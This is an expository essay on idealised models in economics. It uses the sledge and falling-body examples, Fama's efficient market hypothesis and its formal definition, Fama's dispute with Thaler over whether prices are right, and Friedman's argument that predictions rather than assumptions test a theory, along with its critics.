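# False models in economics and the status of the efficient market hypothesis

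## Idealised models and the question they raise

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that market prices fully reflect available information. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out its standard definition in 1970 and shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics for research on the prices of shares and other assets. Richard Thaler, who teaches at the same business school as Fama, is a critic of the hypothesis. He is a behavioural economist, who studies how people's decisions depart from those of a perfectly rational person. In 2016 the school's magazine, Chicago Booth Review, filmed the two men in discussion. The host asked whether the hypothesis implied that a price is right at any particular moment. Fama agreed that it did, and added: "it's a model. It's not completely true." He said that no model is completely true, because models approximate the world,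 and that we should ask for which purposes the approximation is good. He considered the EMH a good one for almost every purpose.

Scientists usually propose a hypothesis to find out whether it is true. Fama grants in advance that the efficient market hypothesis is false, but he keeps it. Economists and physicists often use assumptions they know to be false. Economists reason about buyers who know everything and trades that cost nothing, and physicists reason about surfaces without friction. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what justifies this practice, and their disagreement bears directly on what Fama's critics would have to show.

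### The vocabulary of markets

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. Its holder receives a portion of any profits the company pays out, called dividends, and can sell the share. The return on a share is the holder's gain over some period as a percentage of the purchase price. Someone who buys a share at 100 dollars, collects 3 dollars in dividends and sells at 105 dollars earns a return of 8 per cent.

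The expected return on an asset is the average gain investors can anticipate, given what they know now. A share with an even chance of gaining 30 per cent or losing 10 per cent has an expected return of 10 per cent, although neither outcome is a gain of 10 per cent. Risk is the uncertainty around that average. Most investors dislike risk, so a risky asset has to deliver a higher return on average than a safe one, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains.

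Investors get the higher return by paying a lower price. If they expect a share to be worth 110 dollars in a year, dividends included, the expected return is a little under 5 per cent at a price of 105 dollars today and 10 per cent at a price of 100 dollars. If the share is risky, buyers hold back until the price is low enough to compensate them for the risk. For given future payments, a lower price means a higher expected return. The fundamental value of an asset is the value today of the future payments that investors expect from it. To an investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year, 110 dollars due in a year is worth 100 dollars now.

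Competition is supposed to bring information into prices. If some traders see a sign that a share will be worth more, and its price does not yet reflect this, they buy it and push the price up until it is no longer a bargain. A Chicago Booth article on Fama's prize describes the process this way and attributes much of the confusion about "efficiency" to ignorance of the definition. The word refers here only to information, so a market could be efficient in this sense and still leave most people poor.

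Arbitrage is the buying and selling of equivalent assets at different prices for a riskless profit. Thaler gave the example of a person so fond of 20-dollar bills that he will give a hundred dollars for four of them. Anyone can trade with him repeatedly and make 20 dollars each time. Fama accepted the example but pointed out that a person who merely likes apples better than oranges offers nobody a sure profit, because apples and oranges are different goods. Economists who argue about share prices are often arguing about whether two shares with different prices are equivalent, like the hundred dollars and five twenties, or different goods, like apples and oranges.

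An index fund holds the whole market, or a fixed list of shares, without picking among them. The list is usually a market index such as the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies and serves as a measure of the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Index Funds*, the managers of such a fund need no analysts to choose shares, which can keep costs down. If two funds' holdings perform identically, the guide adds, the cheaper fund will generally leave the investor with more money. An actively managed fund pays people to find shares that will do better than the index. If prices already reflect whatever those people could find out, their salaries add to the fund's costs without improving its returns. This argument for index funds is the best-known practical use of the efficient market hypothesis.

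### Models and their false statements

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which philosophers call the model's target. The researcher works out what happens in the model and applies the conclusion to the target. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann give the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the shape of the real car but not its material. An economist's model is more often a set of equations or a diagram. According to *Models and Modelling in Economics* (Morgan and Knuuttila, 2008), the word "model" entered economics in the 1930s with the early econometricians, who applied statistics to economic data, though economists had drawn supply and demand curves long before. Modelling became a widely recognised way of doing economics only after the 1950s.

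A sledge on a snowy hill shows the different ways in which a model can fall short of its target. The hill is 10 metres high. The textbook model, which leaves out friction, gives the sledge's speed at the bottom as v = √(2gh), where h is the height of the hill and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. That works out to 14 metres per second.

The sledge model leaves out the sledge's colour. This is an abstraction because it omits a feature without saying anything false about it. Frigg and Hartmann's example is a model of the planets that gives their positions over time and disregards all their other properties. The sledge model also includes the statement that friction is zero. This is an idealisation, a deliberate false statement made to simplify or to isolate something. The two are easy to confuse because a modeller can introduce an idealisation without stating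 it. Someone who never mentions friction but uses a formula that holds only without it has still assumed that friction is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that philosophers disagree about this distinction, and that some count the neglect of a real cause as abstraction.

Idealisations are false, but the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, distinguishes them from errors, which people make believing them to be true, and from lies, which people tell to make others believe them. They also differ from hypotheses awaiting a test. Researchers drop a hypothesis when they find that it is false, but they know from the start that an idealisation is false, so they would drop it only for some other reason. Idealisations also tend to set something at an extreme, typically zero or infinity. Morgan and Knuuttila's examples from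 economics include perfect knowledge and zero transaction costs (the costs of making a trade). The EMH involves a similar idealisation. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to his 1970 article, gave zero information and trading costs as a precondition for the strong version of the hypothesis.

Mäki thinks researchers idealise partly because the world is too complicated for human minds to take in whole, but he puts more weight on what idealisations let them do. Idealisations can work like the controls in a laboratory. An economist may set a country's exports and imports at zero, even though she knows it trades, to see what the domestic forces do without disturbance from abroad. An idealised model can also serve as a benchmark. Nobody expects to observe the state it describes, but researchers can describe and try to explain how the actual world deviates from it.

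We do not yet know whether 14 metres per second is a useful answer for the person on the sledge. An approximation is a false statement close enough to the truth for a stated purpose and margin of error. To find out whether the model has produced one, we have to put the friction back. Philosophers call this de-idealisation, which means replacing a false assumption with a truer one and seeing how the result changes. With friction, the formula becomes v = √(2gh(1 − μ/tan θ)), where θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures the friction between the snow and the runners. If μ is 0.05, the sledge arrives at 13.4 metres per second on a slope of 30 degrees, so the frictionless answer is about 5 per cent too high. On a slope of 5 degrees it arrives at 9.2 metres per second, and the frictionless answer is more than 50 per cent too high. On a slope of 2 degrees the sledge does not move, but the frictionless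 model still gives 14 metres per second.

The same false statement barely affected the answer on the steep slope but made it badly wrong on the gentle one, and no one could have predicted this from the statement alone. (The corrected model is also false, since it leaves out the air.) How much error is tolerable depends on the user. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, remarks that an error of 10 per cent may be a good result in one context and a gross mismatch in another.

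John Norton, a philosopher of physics, defines the terms a little differently. For him an approximation is an inexact description of the real thing, while an idealisation is a separate system, real or imaginary, whose properties describe the real thing inexactly. His example is a body falling through a medium that resists it weakly. Early in the fall its speed is very nearly gt, where t is the time since it began to fall, so giving its speed as gt is an approximation. We idealise if we go further and reason about a second, imaginary body falling in a vacuum, for which gt is exactly right. As the fall continues, the real body settles towards a steady speed, while the imaginary one keeps accelerating.

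Norton's division usefully separates inventing an imaginary system from claiming that the real one resembles it, and only the claim needs evidence. When Fama calls the EMH a good approximation, he is making a claim about real markets, and no one can check that claim without a stated purpose and margin of error.

Checking it is harder than checking the sledge model, because physicists know how to add the friction back in. The economist Tjalling Koopmans hoped for something similar in economics. In 1957 he pictured economic theory as a sequence of models that treat aspects of reality first in isolation and then in increasingly realistic combinations. Morgan and Knuuttila allow that parts of economics have developed this way, but they find it difficult to describe the larger changes in economic models as steps towards realism. The problem is acute for share prices, because nobody has an agreed,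 fuller theory of what each share ought to cost, so there is no equivalent of the 13.4 metres per second to check the simple answer against.

### What a theory is for

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on its purpose, and philosophers have long disagreed about what purposes scientific theories have. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, sets out the two main positions. Instrumentalists hold that the goals of science are ultimately wholly practical, and that theories are tools to be judged by how well they predict. Realists also want useful predictions, but they think theories should aim at truth about the world, including its causes. For them, a theory that predicts well but is false about what lies behind the outcomes it predicts has achieved only part of its aim.

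Daniel Hausman uses ancient astronomy as an illustration. Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre of the universe and had the planets move on small circles that moved along larger ones. The scheme fitted the observed positions well enough to yield a much more accurate calendar. But it made no physical sense by the standards of the time, because the heavens in Aristotle's physics consisted of solid crystalline spheres that left no room for the small circles. This was a problem for anyone who wanted to know how the heavens worked, though people who wanted calendars and navigation could ignore it.

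Realists, like instrumentalists, can accept false assumptions. A realist can use the frictionless hill if it comes with something true, for example that gravity is the main cause of the sledge's speed and that friction on this slope makes little difference. Mäki defends idealisations on such grounds. Instrumentalists, in turn, cannot always ignore causes. Hausman notes that economists could for a while predict unemployment from inflation using the Phillips curve, a statistical relation between the two, but the relation broke down when governments tried to use it to control unemployment. Prediction requires a stable correlation, but intervening is a practical purpose too, and people who want to intervene need to know what causes what.

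The choice between the two views affects what would count as success for the EMH. An investor might put her savings in an index fund, on the assumption that prices reflect all available information, and do better than most people who pick shares. An instrumentalist concerned only with her savings could stop there. A realist would want to know why the assumption had worked. The investor's results would look much the same whether prices are close to fundamental values or often far from them in ways that nobody can predict well enough, or trade on cheaply enough, to make money.

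They would not look the same to a company deciding whether to build a factory. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama 1970) describes the ideal as a market whose prices give accurate signals for allocating resources, so that firms can rely on them when deciding what to produce and where to invest. If prices are wrong but no one can beat the market, they are good enough for the saver but will mislead the firm. In the Chicago Booth Review discussion, Thaler separated the question of whether anyone can beat the market from the question of whether prices are correct. He said that he and Fama were in virtually complete agreement on the first question, but they disagreed on the second.

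### Two questions

When is a known falsehood in a model acceptable? One possible answer is that it is acceptable if the model predicts well, though this leaves open which predictions count. Another is that it is acceptable if it makes no difference to the result, but applying this test requires a way to find out what difference it makes. Some false assumptions may also be acceptable because they help to explain something, even in a model that predicts rather badly.

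The other question is whether an acceptable answer defends the EMH against its critics. Fama does not deny that trading costs money or that investors lack full knowledge, so objections on those grounds do not contradict him. Thaler also accepts that every model simplifies, and he uses this one himself as advice to investors, but he holds that market prices can still be badly wrong. To answer him, Fama has to show that the hypothesis is a good model for the use in dispute, since Thaler already accepts that it is a model.

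## What the efficient market hypothesis states and assumes

Fama and Thaler cannot settle whether the efficient market hypothesis is good enough for a given use unless they agree on what it means. Its meaning has never been entirely clear. Delcey, in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, argues that it has had more than one meaning since Samuelson and Fama introduced it in 1965. This is partly because economists knew that share prices moved almost at random well before they could explain why a working market should behave that way.

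### From random prices to a theory

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed as a "fundamental principle" that speculation should be a fair game, in which the speculator's expected profit is zero. Economists ignored his work for sixty years, but Fama credits him with the first statement and test of the random walk model, in which each price change is independent of the ones before it.

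Research revived with the arrival of computers. In 1953 the statistician Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in nineteen indices of British industrial shares and in the prices of cotton and wheat. He wrote that it looked as if once a week "the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the current price. Kendall expected economists to reject the idea, but evidence for it accumulated and they felt obliged to explain it.

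In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015), the economist Paul Samuelson deduced that if traders anticipate prices properly, past price changes are uncorrelated with the next one. A futures contract, for example, fixes a price today for wheat delivered in December. Suppose traders set that price at their average forecast of what wheat will cost in December. They will learn something tomorrow and revise the forecast, but they cannot expect today to raise or lower it, because they would already have done so. The expected change is therefore zero, and prices in this model move unpredictably because traders forecast well.

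Samuelson proved that good forecasting implies unpredictable prices. His proof does not show that unpredictable prices imply good forecasting, since prices might be unpredictable for some other reason. The encyclopedia article *Efficient-market hypothesis* notes that people often cite the proof as if it did, and quotes Samuelson's warning from the paper containing the proof: "From a nonempirical base of axioms you never get empirical results."

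Fama also published on the subject in 1965, and Delcey and Sergi's *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Rational Expectations* credits him with the first use of the expression "efficient market". He argued then that the random walk was an adequate description for a trader as long as knowledge of past prices could not raise the trader's expected profits above those of buying and holding. He was already treating the random walk as an approximation for a stated purpose. Five years later he quoted this passage as an example of his own lack of rigour, because a market can meet the condition on expected profits without following a random walk.

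### The formula of 1970

In the 1970 article Fama remarked that the definition of an efficient market, one whose prices "fully reflect" available information, is too general to test. He made it more exact with a formula:

E(p̃ⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = [1 + E(r̃ⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | Φₜ)] × pⱼ,ₜ

The price of share j at the present date t is pⱼ,ₜ. Its price one period later, with any dividends reinvested, is pⱼ,ₜ₊₁, and rⱼ,ₜ₊₁ is the return over that period. The tildes mark quantities not yet known. Φₜ (the Greek capital phi) is the set of information that, according to the hypothesis, today's price fully reflects. E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the upright bar means "given". In words, the expected price next period, given the information, equals today's price times one plus the expected return.

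The equation holds in any market because the return is defined as the change in price divided by today's price. The hypothesis adds two substantive claims, that the expected return is the one investors require, which a pricing model has to specify, and that the market has used all the information in Φₜ to set the price. Fama also conceded that the idea of efficiency gives no special importance to the expected value, which is only one way to summarise the possible returns, but he thought a testable theory needed some such assumption.

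Suppose a firm's only asset is a drug awaiting a regulator's decision. In a year, each share will be worth 150 dollars if the regulator approves the drug and 50 dollars if not. Given the available evidence, the chance of approval is 0.6, so the expected value is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 = 110 dollars. If investors require a 10 per cent return on a share with this much risk, the price today is 110 / 1.10 = 100 dollars.

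A year later the share is worth either 150 or 50 dollars, and the price of 100 looks wrong either way. After an approval, people will wonder why anyone sold so cheaply, and after a rejection they may talk of a bubble. Yet the price was efficient, because nobody could have known the outcome when they traded. The economist John Cochrane says in the Chicago Booth article on Fama's prize that an efficient market can likewise have crashes, as long as nobody could predict them.

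Investors in the drug firm gain 50 per cent or lose 50 per cent. That is 40 points more or 60 points less than the 10 per cent they required, and the average difference is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. Fama calls this a fair game. Investors can still expect to make money, but no more than the return they require for the risk.

Under the hypothesis, no trading rule based on the information in Φₜ has an expected gain above the required return. Such a rule sets the number of dollars, αⱼ, to invest today in each share j. Its expected gain above the required return is the sum, over all shares, of αⱼ times the expected excess return on share j. Each expected excess return is zero, so the sum is zero for any choice of amounts.

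News should move the price at once. Suppose trial results due next week are equally likely to raise the chance of approval to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. The price will jump to about 118 dollars or drop to about 82. The average is 100, today's price, as Samuelson's argument requires. If the price rose gradually to 118 over the month after good results, anyone could buy on the day of the announcement and collect the rest of the rise.

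### Why this is weaker than a random walk

In *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, a 2024 interview on The Joe Walker Podcast, the host suggested to Fama that under the hypothesis prices should roughly follow a random walk. Fama answered, "False." A random walk requires the whole distribution of returns (each possible return and its probability) to be the same every period, whatever investors know, whereas the 1970 formula concerns only the average return.

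The spread of returns can therefore change in an efficient market. The drug firm's shares will move much more in the week of the trial results than in a quiet week. Fama reported that large daily price changes tend to follow large ones, but that the later changes are as likely to be up as down. This clustering of large changes contradicts the random walk, but a trader who knows only that prices will move sharply tomorrow does not know whether to buy or sell.

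The average return can change too, which makes returns predictable even in an efficient market. Cochrane (2013), in *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize*, gives the example of a recession, when people worry about their jobs and few want to hold risky assets. If investors come to require 20 per cent instead of 10 on the drug firm, its price falls to about 92 dollars, though its prospects have not changed. Anyone who knows about the recession can correctly forecast higher returns than usual. The shares are still not a bargain, because the extra return is payment for a risk that people now find harder to bear.

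Fama treats the random walk as a special case, which arises when investors' tastes and the flow of news happen to combine so that the distribution of returns stays the same over time. In that case, past returns are the best guide to the range of future returns, but their order adds no information.

### Three conditions that would be enough

Fama listed three conditions that would together guarantee efficiency: trading costs nothing, all available information is free to everyone, and everyone agrees on what the information implies for today's price and for the distribution of future prices. He added that no real market fits this description. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a market might be efficient without them.

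High commissions, for example, may keep people from trading often, but when they do trade, the price can still reflect everything they know. It may be enough for "sufficient numbers" of investors to have ready access to the trial results. Investors may also disagree about the drug's chances, but this does not make the market inefficient unless some of them consistently estimate those chances more accurately than the market price implies.

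Pointing out that trading costs money therefore does not refute the hypothesis. In the sledge model, any friction changes the speed at the bottom of the hill, whereas here a condition can fail without changing the price. But Fama also cannot derive the efficiency of real markets from conditions they do not meet. He called all three failures potential sources of inefficiency and said that the major goal of empirical work was to measure their effects.

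In the same article, Fama called the claim that prices fully reflect all available information an "extreme null hypothesis" and wrote that "we do not expect it to be literally true." A null hypothesis is a statement that researchers set up in order to weigh the evidence against it. Fama's remark to Thaler in 2016 that the model is not completely true was therefore consistent with his view in 1970. But he used the hypothesis in two different ways in the 1970 article. He wrote that its most extreme version is probably best viewed as a benchmark for judging how much deviations matter, and he also found the hypothesis "a good first (and second) approximation to reality" for most investors' purposes. Only the second use requires evidence that the hypothesis is close to the truth, since a benchmark can be useful even when it is far from it.

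### Weak, semi-strong and strong

Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis by the information included in Φₜ, to find out where the hypothesis breaks down. In weak-form tests, Φₜ contains only past prices or returns. Semi-strong tests add other public information, such as earnings announcements. Strong-form tests check whether anyone has private information that prices do not reflect.

If someone could predict the drug firm's returns from its past prices, that would be evidence against even the weak form. If the price took a month to react to published trial results, that would be evidence against the semi-strong form. If a scientist at the firm learned of good results before they were published and paid 100 dollars for a share that her information implied was worth 118, her profit would be evidence against only the strong form. Fama reported in 1970 that researchers had documented this kind of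 privileged access only for corporate insiders, like the scientist, and for specialists, the exchange dealers who could see other people's unfilled orders.

In his 1991 sequel, Fama widened the weak-form category to cover all tests for return predictability, and renamed the semi-strong and strong categories "event studies" and "tests for private information". On The Joe Walker Podcast, Walker asked him whether he found the semi-strong version of the hypothesis the most plausible. Fama replied that the old terms no longer made sense, because they had described "the nature of the tests that people were doing" and not the market itself. He had used them less strictly in 1970, when he also wrote of a "strong-form efficient markets model". He preferred to ask who the market is efficient for. It may be efficient for everyone who lacks the scientist's information, though not for the scientist herself.

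### Efficiency up to a cost

By 1991 Fama had changed his mind about two of the three conditions, and regarded costless trading and costless information as necessary for the extreme version of the hypothesis. He cited Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who had argued that nobody would pay to collect information if prices already reflected it. Since trading and information costs are surely positive, he wrote, the extreme version is "surely false".

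Fama called a 1978 version by the economist Michael Jensen more sensible. In that version, prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on any more of it would not exceed the cost. Suppose an analyst could pay a consultant 50,000 dollars to learn that the drug's chance of approval is 0.62 and not 0.60. The shares would then be worth about 101.80 dollars each. If she could buy 10,000 of them before her own buying pushed up the price, she would gain about 18,000 dollars, which is 32,000 less than the consultant's fee. So she does not hire the consultant, and the price stays at 100 dollars, which is consistent with Jensen's version but not with the extreme one.

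Fama had already read some of the evidence this way in 1970. He and Marshall Blume had tested rules for buying a share after a small rise and selling it after a small fall. With the smallest triggers, these rules did better than buying and holding before trading costs. But even a trader with a seat on the New York Stock Exchange paid about 0.1 per cent in fees to buy and sell, and the rules required so many trades that these fees wiped out the advantage. Fama thought departures this small hardly justified calling the market inefficient.

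Jensen's version gives the hypothesis a margin of error, which every approximation needs. Fama wrote in 1991 that the hypothesis is a good approximation where deviations from the extreme version are within information and trading costs. He kept the extreme version as his benchmark because it spared him the "messy problem" of deciding which costs are reasonable. Anyone who relies on Jensen's version has to face that problem and measure the costs separately. Otherwise they could explain away every mispriced share by supposing that the error cost too much to correct, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. The margin shows only when a wrong price is not worth trading on, and it puts no fixed limit on how wrong the price can be.

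### Beating the market and getting prices right

People often confuse the two claims that Thaler separated, that nobody can reliably beat the market and that prices are right. Beating the market means earning more than the required return by trading on available information. Prices are right if each is the best estimate of fundamental value that the available information allows. Charron (2017), in *Inefficient Debate*, calls the first claim technical efficiency and the second fundamental efficiency, and argues that the debate rests on an unstated assumption that the first implies the second. According to *Efficient Market Hypothesis, Eugene Fama and Paul Samuelson*, a history based partly on Samuelson's archives, a similar confusion dates from the 1960s, when Fama and Samuelson were developing the theory.

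If prices are right, nobody can reliably beat the market, for the reason already given about trading rules. But prices can be wrong even when nobody can beat the market. Suppose every investor misreads the drug firm's published data and puts the chance of approval at 0.8, when a careful reader would have said 0.6. The shares trade at 118 dollars instead of 100. That price is wrong, but nobody beats the market because nobody reads the data any better.

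A mistake like this would probably not last if investors made it about every drug firm, because drugs would fail more often than the prices implied, and someone would eventually notice and bet against the shares. A lasting error has to be hard to detect. In the 1980s Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers described models in which prices swing far away from fundamental value and return to it very slowly. Fama illustrated the idea with a share whose fundamental value never changes. If that value is 100 dollars, the price is 150, and the price is expected to close a thousandth of the gap each day, the expected fall tomorrow is 5 cents. Hardly anyone will notice this if the price ordinarily moves by a dollar or two a day, and more than half the gap will remain after two and a half years. A trader who suspected that the share was overpriced could borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back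 for less, but the price might well rise to 200 first.

Fama agreed that the market in such a model is highly inefficient and that tests on short-term returns would not detect the inefficiency. Returns in the model are partly predictable because the swings eventually reverse, so a patient investor with enough data could in principle profit. But sixty years of prices contain only twelve separate five-year periods, which is very little data.

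On The Joe Walker Podcast, Walker gave Fama a summary of the hypothesis borrowed from Thaler, that the price is right and there is no free lunch. Fama replied, "You have to tell me what that means." His request was reasonable, since a price can only be right according to some pricing model. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey by the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that nobody is confident any existing model fully captures the link between economic fundamentals and asset prices. This is as much a problem for Fama as for his critics, because without an agreed account of the right price, he cannot infer that prices are right from investors' failure to beat the market.

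## Friedman's argument that predictions, not assumptions, test a theory

No real market meets the three conditions that Fama listed in 1970, but he still called the efficient market hypothesis a good approximation, based on evidence of how prices behave. Milton Friedman, who taught at the same university, had argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge every theory this way, by its predictions and not its assumptions. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, quotes an estimate that Friedman's essay is the only work on method that many economists, perhaps most, have read.

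Friedman was defending the theory of the firm, in which a firm seeking the largest possible profit expands its output as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs to make. A bakery that can make another loaf for 2 dollars and sell it for 3, without cutting the price of its other loaves, should bake it. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists in Britain and the United States asked businessmen how they made their decisions and found few who reasoned like this. Some said they worked out their average cost and added a margin. Critics concluded that the theory was false. Friedman thought the surveys were almost useless as a test, and compared them to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

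### The argument in steps

Friedman's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict things not yet observed. The predictions that matter are those about the class of phenomena the theory is meant to explain.
2. Every theory is descriptively false, because it explains a lot with a little. It picks out a few influences and ignores the rest.
3. It is therefore no objection to a theory that its assumptions are unrealistic. What matters is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand".
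4. The only way to find that out is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough.
5. Comparing the assumptions with reality is therefore not a further test of the theory.

Friedman wrote that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's hair and eyes. Critics don't want that much detail, and most would say that a theory can safely ignore a businessman's eye colour but not his costs. Costs do affect his behaviour more, but Friedman argued that we can learn this only by predicting his behaviour with and without each factor and comparing the errors. If so, critics who rank assumptions as more or less realistic already rely on predictions.

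Friedman suggested judging whether a theory predicts accurately enough by comparing it with its rivals. A rival may predict better, but the extra accuracy may not justify the resources it requires. He considered most criticism of the theory of the firm irrelevant because the critics had not offered anything that predicted better.

The most disputed sentence in the essay is "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, objects that by this rule a theory in which firms try to maximise their losses might be better still. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, replies that Friedman ruled this out in a footnote, where he wrote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. Read with the footnote, the sentence makes the more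 modest claim that a theory which explains a great deal will have omitted many details.

### From falling bodies to firms

In a vacuum, a body falls a distance of s = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. Anyone who applies the formula to a ball dropped from a roof treats the ball as if it were falling in a vacuum, although air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman called it foolish to ask, by itself, whether 15 is close enough to zero. The formula works well for a compact ball and very badly for a feather at the same air pressure.

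The formula can be less accurate in conditions closer to a vacuum. The air is much thinner at 30,000 feet, but a ball dropped from an aeroplane at that height departs from the formula far more than the ball dropped from the roof. According to the formula, it falls the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and is then moving at 800 feet per second. The real ball stops accelerating well before it reaches the ground. Friedman concluded that a hypothesis has to include the circumstances in which it works.

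Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, reprints a reply to Friedman by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who spoke at a 1962 session of the American Economic Association on Friedman's method. Simon thought physicists could assume a vacuum because real conditions are sometimes close to one. If conditions are sufficiently close to the assumptions, he argued, the conclusions will be approximately correct. Whether they are close enough depends on the case, and the vacuum formula fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Physicists can explain this failure without testing every height because they know that air resistance grows with speed.

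Friedman's next example was the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree positions itself as if it were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. This correctly implies that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves do not think, study physics or move about, but Friedman replied that the hypothesis concerns only their density, which is the same as if they did. The real reason for the pattern is that leaves grow better in the sun. Friedman preferred this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory with more implications that observation could contradict, not because it is more realistic.

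The two hypotheses make different predictions. If someone puts up a wall on the south side of the tree, leaves that could move at will would rearrange themselves that afternoon, while leaves that grow better in the sun would take months or years to reach the new pattern. The false assumption gives the right answer in settled conditions but the wrong one just after a change.

Friedman gave the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. If asked how he does it, the player may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman wrote that we trust the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. He called it a short step from there to the hypothesis that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and calculated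 the output that would bring the highest expected return.

Friedman supported this step with an argument from selection, as the economist Armen Alchian had done in 1950. A firm may decide what to do by habit, chance or any other method, but it prospers and expands if its behaviour happens to match what a profit-maximiser would have chosen. Otherwise it loses money and can survive only with outside funding. After a while the firms that remain behave much like maximisers, whatever their managers think they are doing. Friedman also argued that economists had used the hypothesis many times without contradicting it, though he admitted that this evidence was extremely hard to document.

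Mäki thinks the comparison with the falling ball is mistaken. A physicist assumes that air pressure is zero in order to set a disturbance aside and study gravity. An economist who assumes that firms pursue profit is stating the main force in her theory, so her assumption corresponds to gravity. The assumption that corresponds to the vacuum is that businessmen have no other motives. If they also care about their reputation, the theory leaves out a disturbance, as Galileo's law does when a ball falls through ordinary air. If they do not pursue profit at all, the theory is like Galileo's law in a world without gravity, and nobody would defend that as a useful simplification.

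The selection argument is supposed to resolve this difficulty by relying on firms' survival instead of their motives. Simon replied that nobody has observed whether firms produce the output that maximises their profit, since economists are no better than firms at working out what that output is. The argument that only maximisers survive has the same weakness, because we cannot tell which surviving firms are maximisers.

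Friedman's best answer is that economists can predict how firms will respond to a change and check the prediction, without observing the maximum. He suggested predicting the effect of a permanent cigarette tax on retail prices by treating the cigarette companies as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the market price. But a manager who adds a margin to average cost will also charge more after a tax, so a rise in price does not show that anyone is maximising, or behaving as if he were.

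The selection argument is also weaker when conditions change. According to Mäki, Koopmans insisted in 1957 that economists who rely on selection should include the selection process in their theory. Selection takes time and favours habits that suit the conditions in which firms have been competing. Governments usually want predictions for the period just after a new tax or law, when the surviving firms may have the wrong habits, much as the tree has its leaves in the wrong places just after someone builds the wall.

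### Incomplete, ideal or false

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel also spoke at the 1962 session. In his paper, published in 1963, he pointed out that people call an assumption unrealistic for different reasons. It may be incomplete, as every finite description is. It may describe an ideal case, such as a perfectly rigid lever, that no real object matches exactly. Or it may be false, or at least very unlikely given the evidence.

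Friedman's wheat traders show only that every theory is incomplete, since leaving out their eye colour is just an abstraction. But the critics of the theory of the firm had complained that it was false, and a theory that includes a false statement about managers will have false consequences somewhere. Mäki similarly distinguishes the whole truth, which no theory contains, from nothing but the truth, which theorists can at least aim for.

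Friedman replied to this in the essay by denying that the formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum. Someone who uses it for a ball claims that the air has no appreciable effect on how far the ball falls in a given time, which is true. In the same way, an economist might claim only that managers' ignorance of their exact costs makes little difference to prices. The philosopher Alan Musgrave later sorted assumptions by the kind of claim the theorist intends. Friedman's reply works, but it undercuts part of his conclusion, because the claim that the air makes little difference is itself about the world, and studying the air is one way to test it.

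At the same session, Samuelson gave Friedman's position the name many economists use for it, the "F-twist", meaning the view that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, however unrealistic its assumptions. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a series of essays on this debate, sets out Samuelson's argument against this view. He called the theory B, the complete set of its consequences C, and its assumptions A. The assumptions are a short way of stating the theory, and the consequences include the theory itself, because every statement implies itself. A, B and C are therefore logically equivalent. If C is true, so is A, and if anything in C is false, something in A is false.

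Friedman wanted to judge a theory by only some of its consequences. If those consequences are true, they support only the part of the theory equivalent to them and the corresponding part of the assumptions. Suppose a theory of the firm implies both that a cigarette tax will raise prices and that managers know what one more carton would cost them to make. If prices rise after the tax but the managers don't know that cost, Samuelson would keep the part of the theory about prices and discard the part about managers.

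The logic is sound, but Friedman never claimed that the whole theory was true. He could also object to the remedy. In the essay he considered replacing the hypothesis about leaves with a list of rules stating where the leaves will be dense on a tree in a level field, on a tree on the north side of a hill among other trees, and so on. The list makes no false statements about leaves, but it never ends. The single false sentence that leaves seek sunlight summarises the list and shows how to extend it to a new tree. The economist Stanley Wong argued in 1973 that a theory equivalent to its own consequences explains nothing. He also criticised Friedman for disregarding explanation in his concern with prediction.

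### What Friedman meant

According to Picchio, the usual reading of Friedman as an instrumentalist began with Nagel's paper. Much in the essay supports this reading. Friedman called prediction the ultimate goal of a positive science, and he often put the word "explain" in quotation marks. In 1979 the economist Lawrence Boland defended the essay as a consistent statement of instrumentalism and said that all its critics had been wrong. Friedman had decided early on not to reply to critiques of the essay, so he did not settle the matter.

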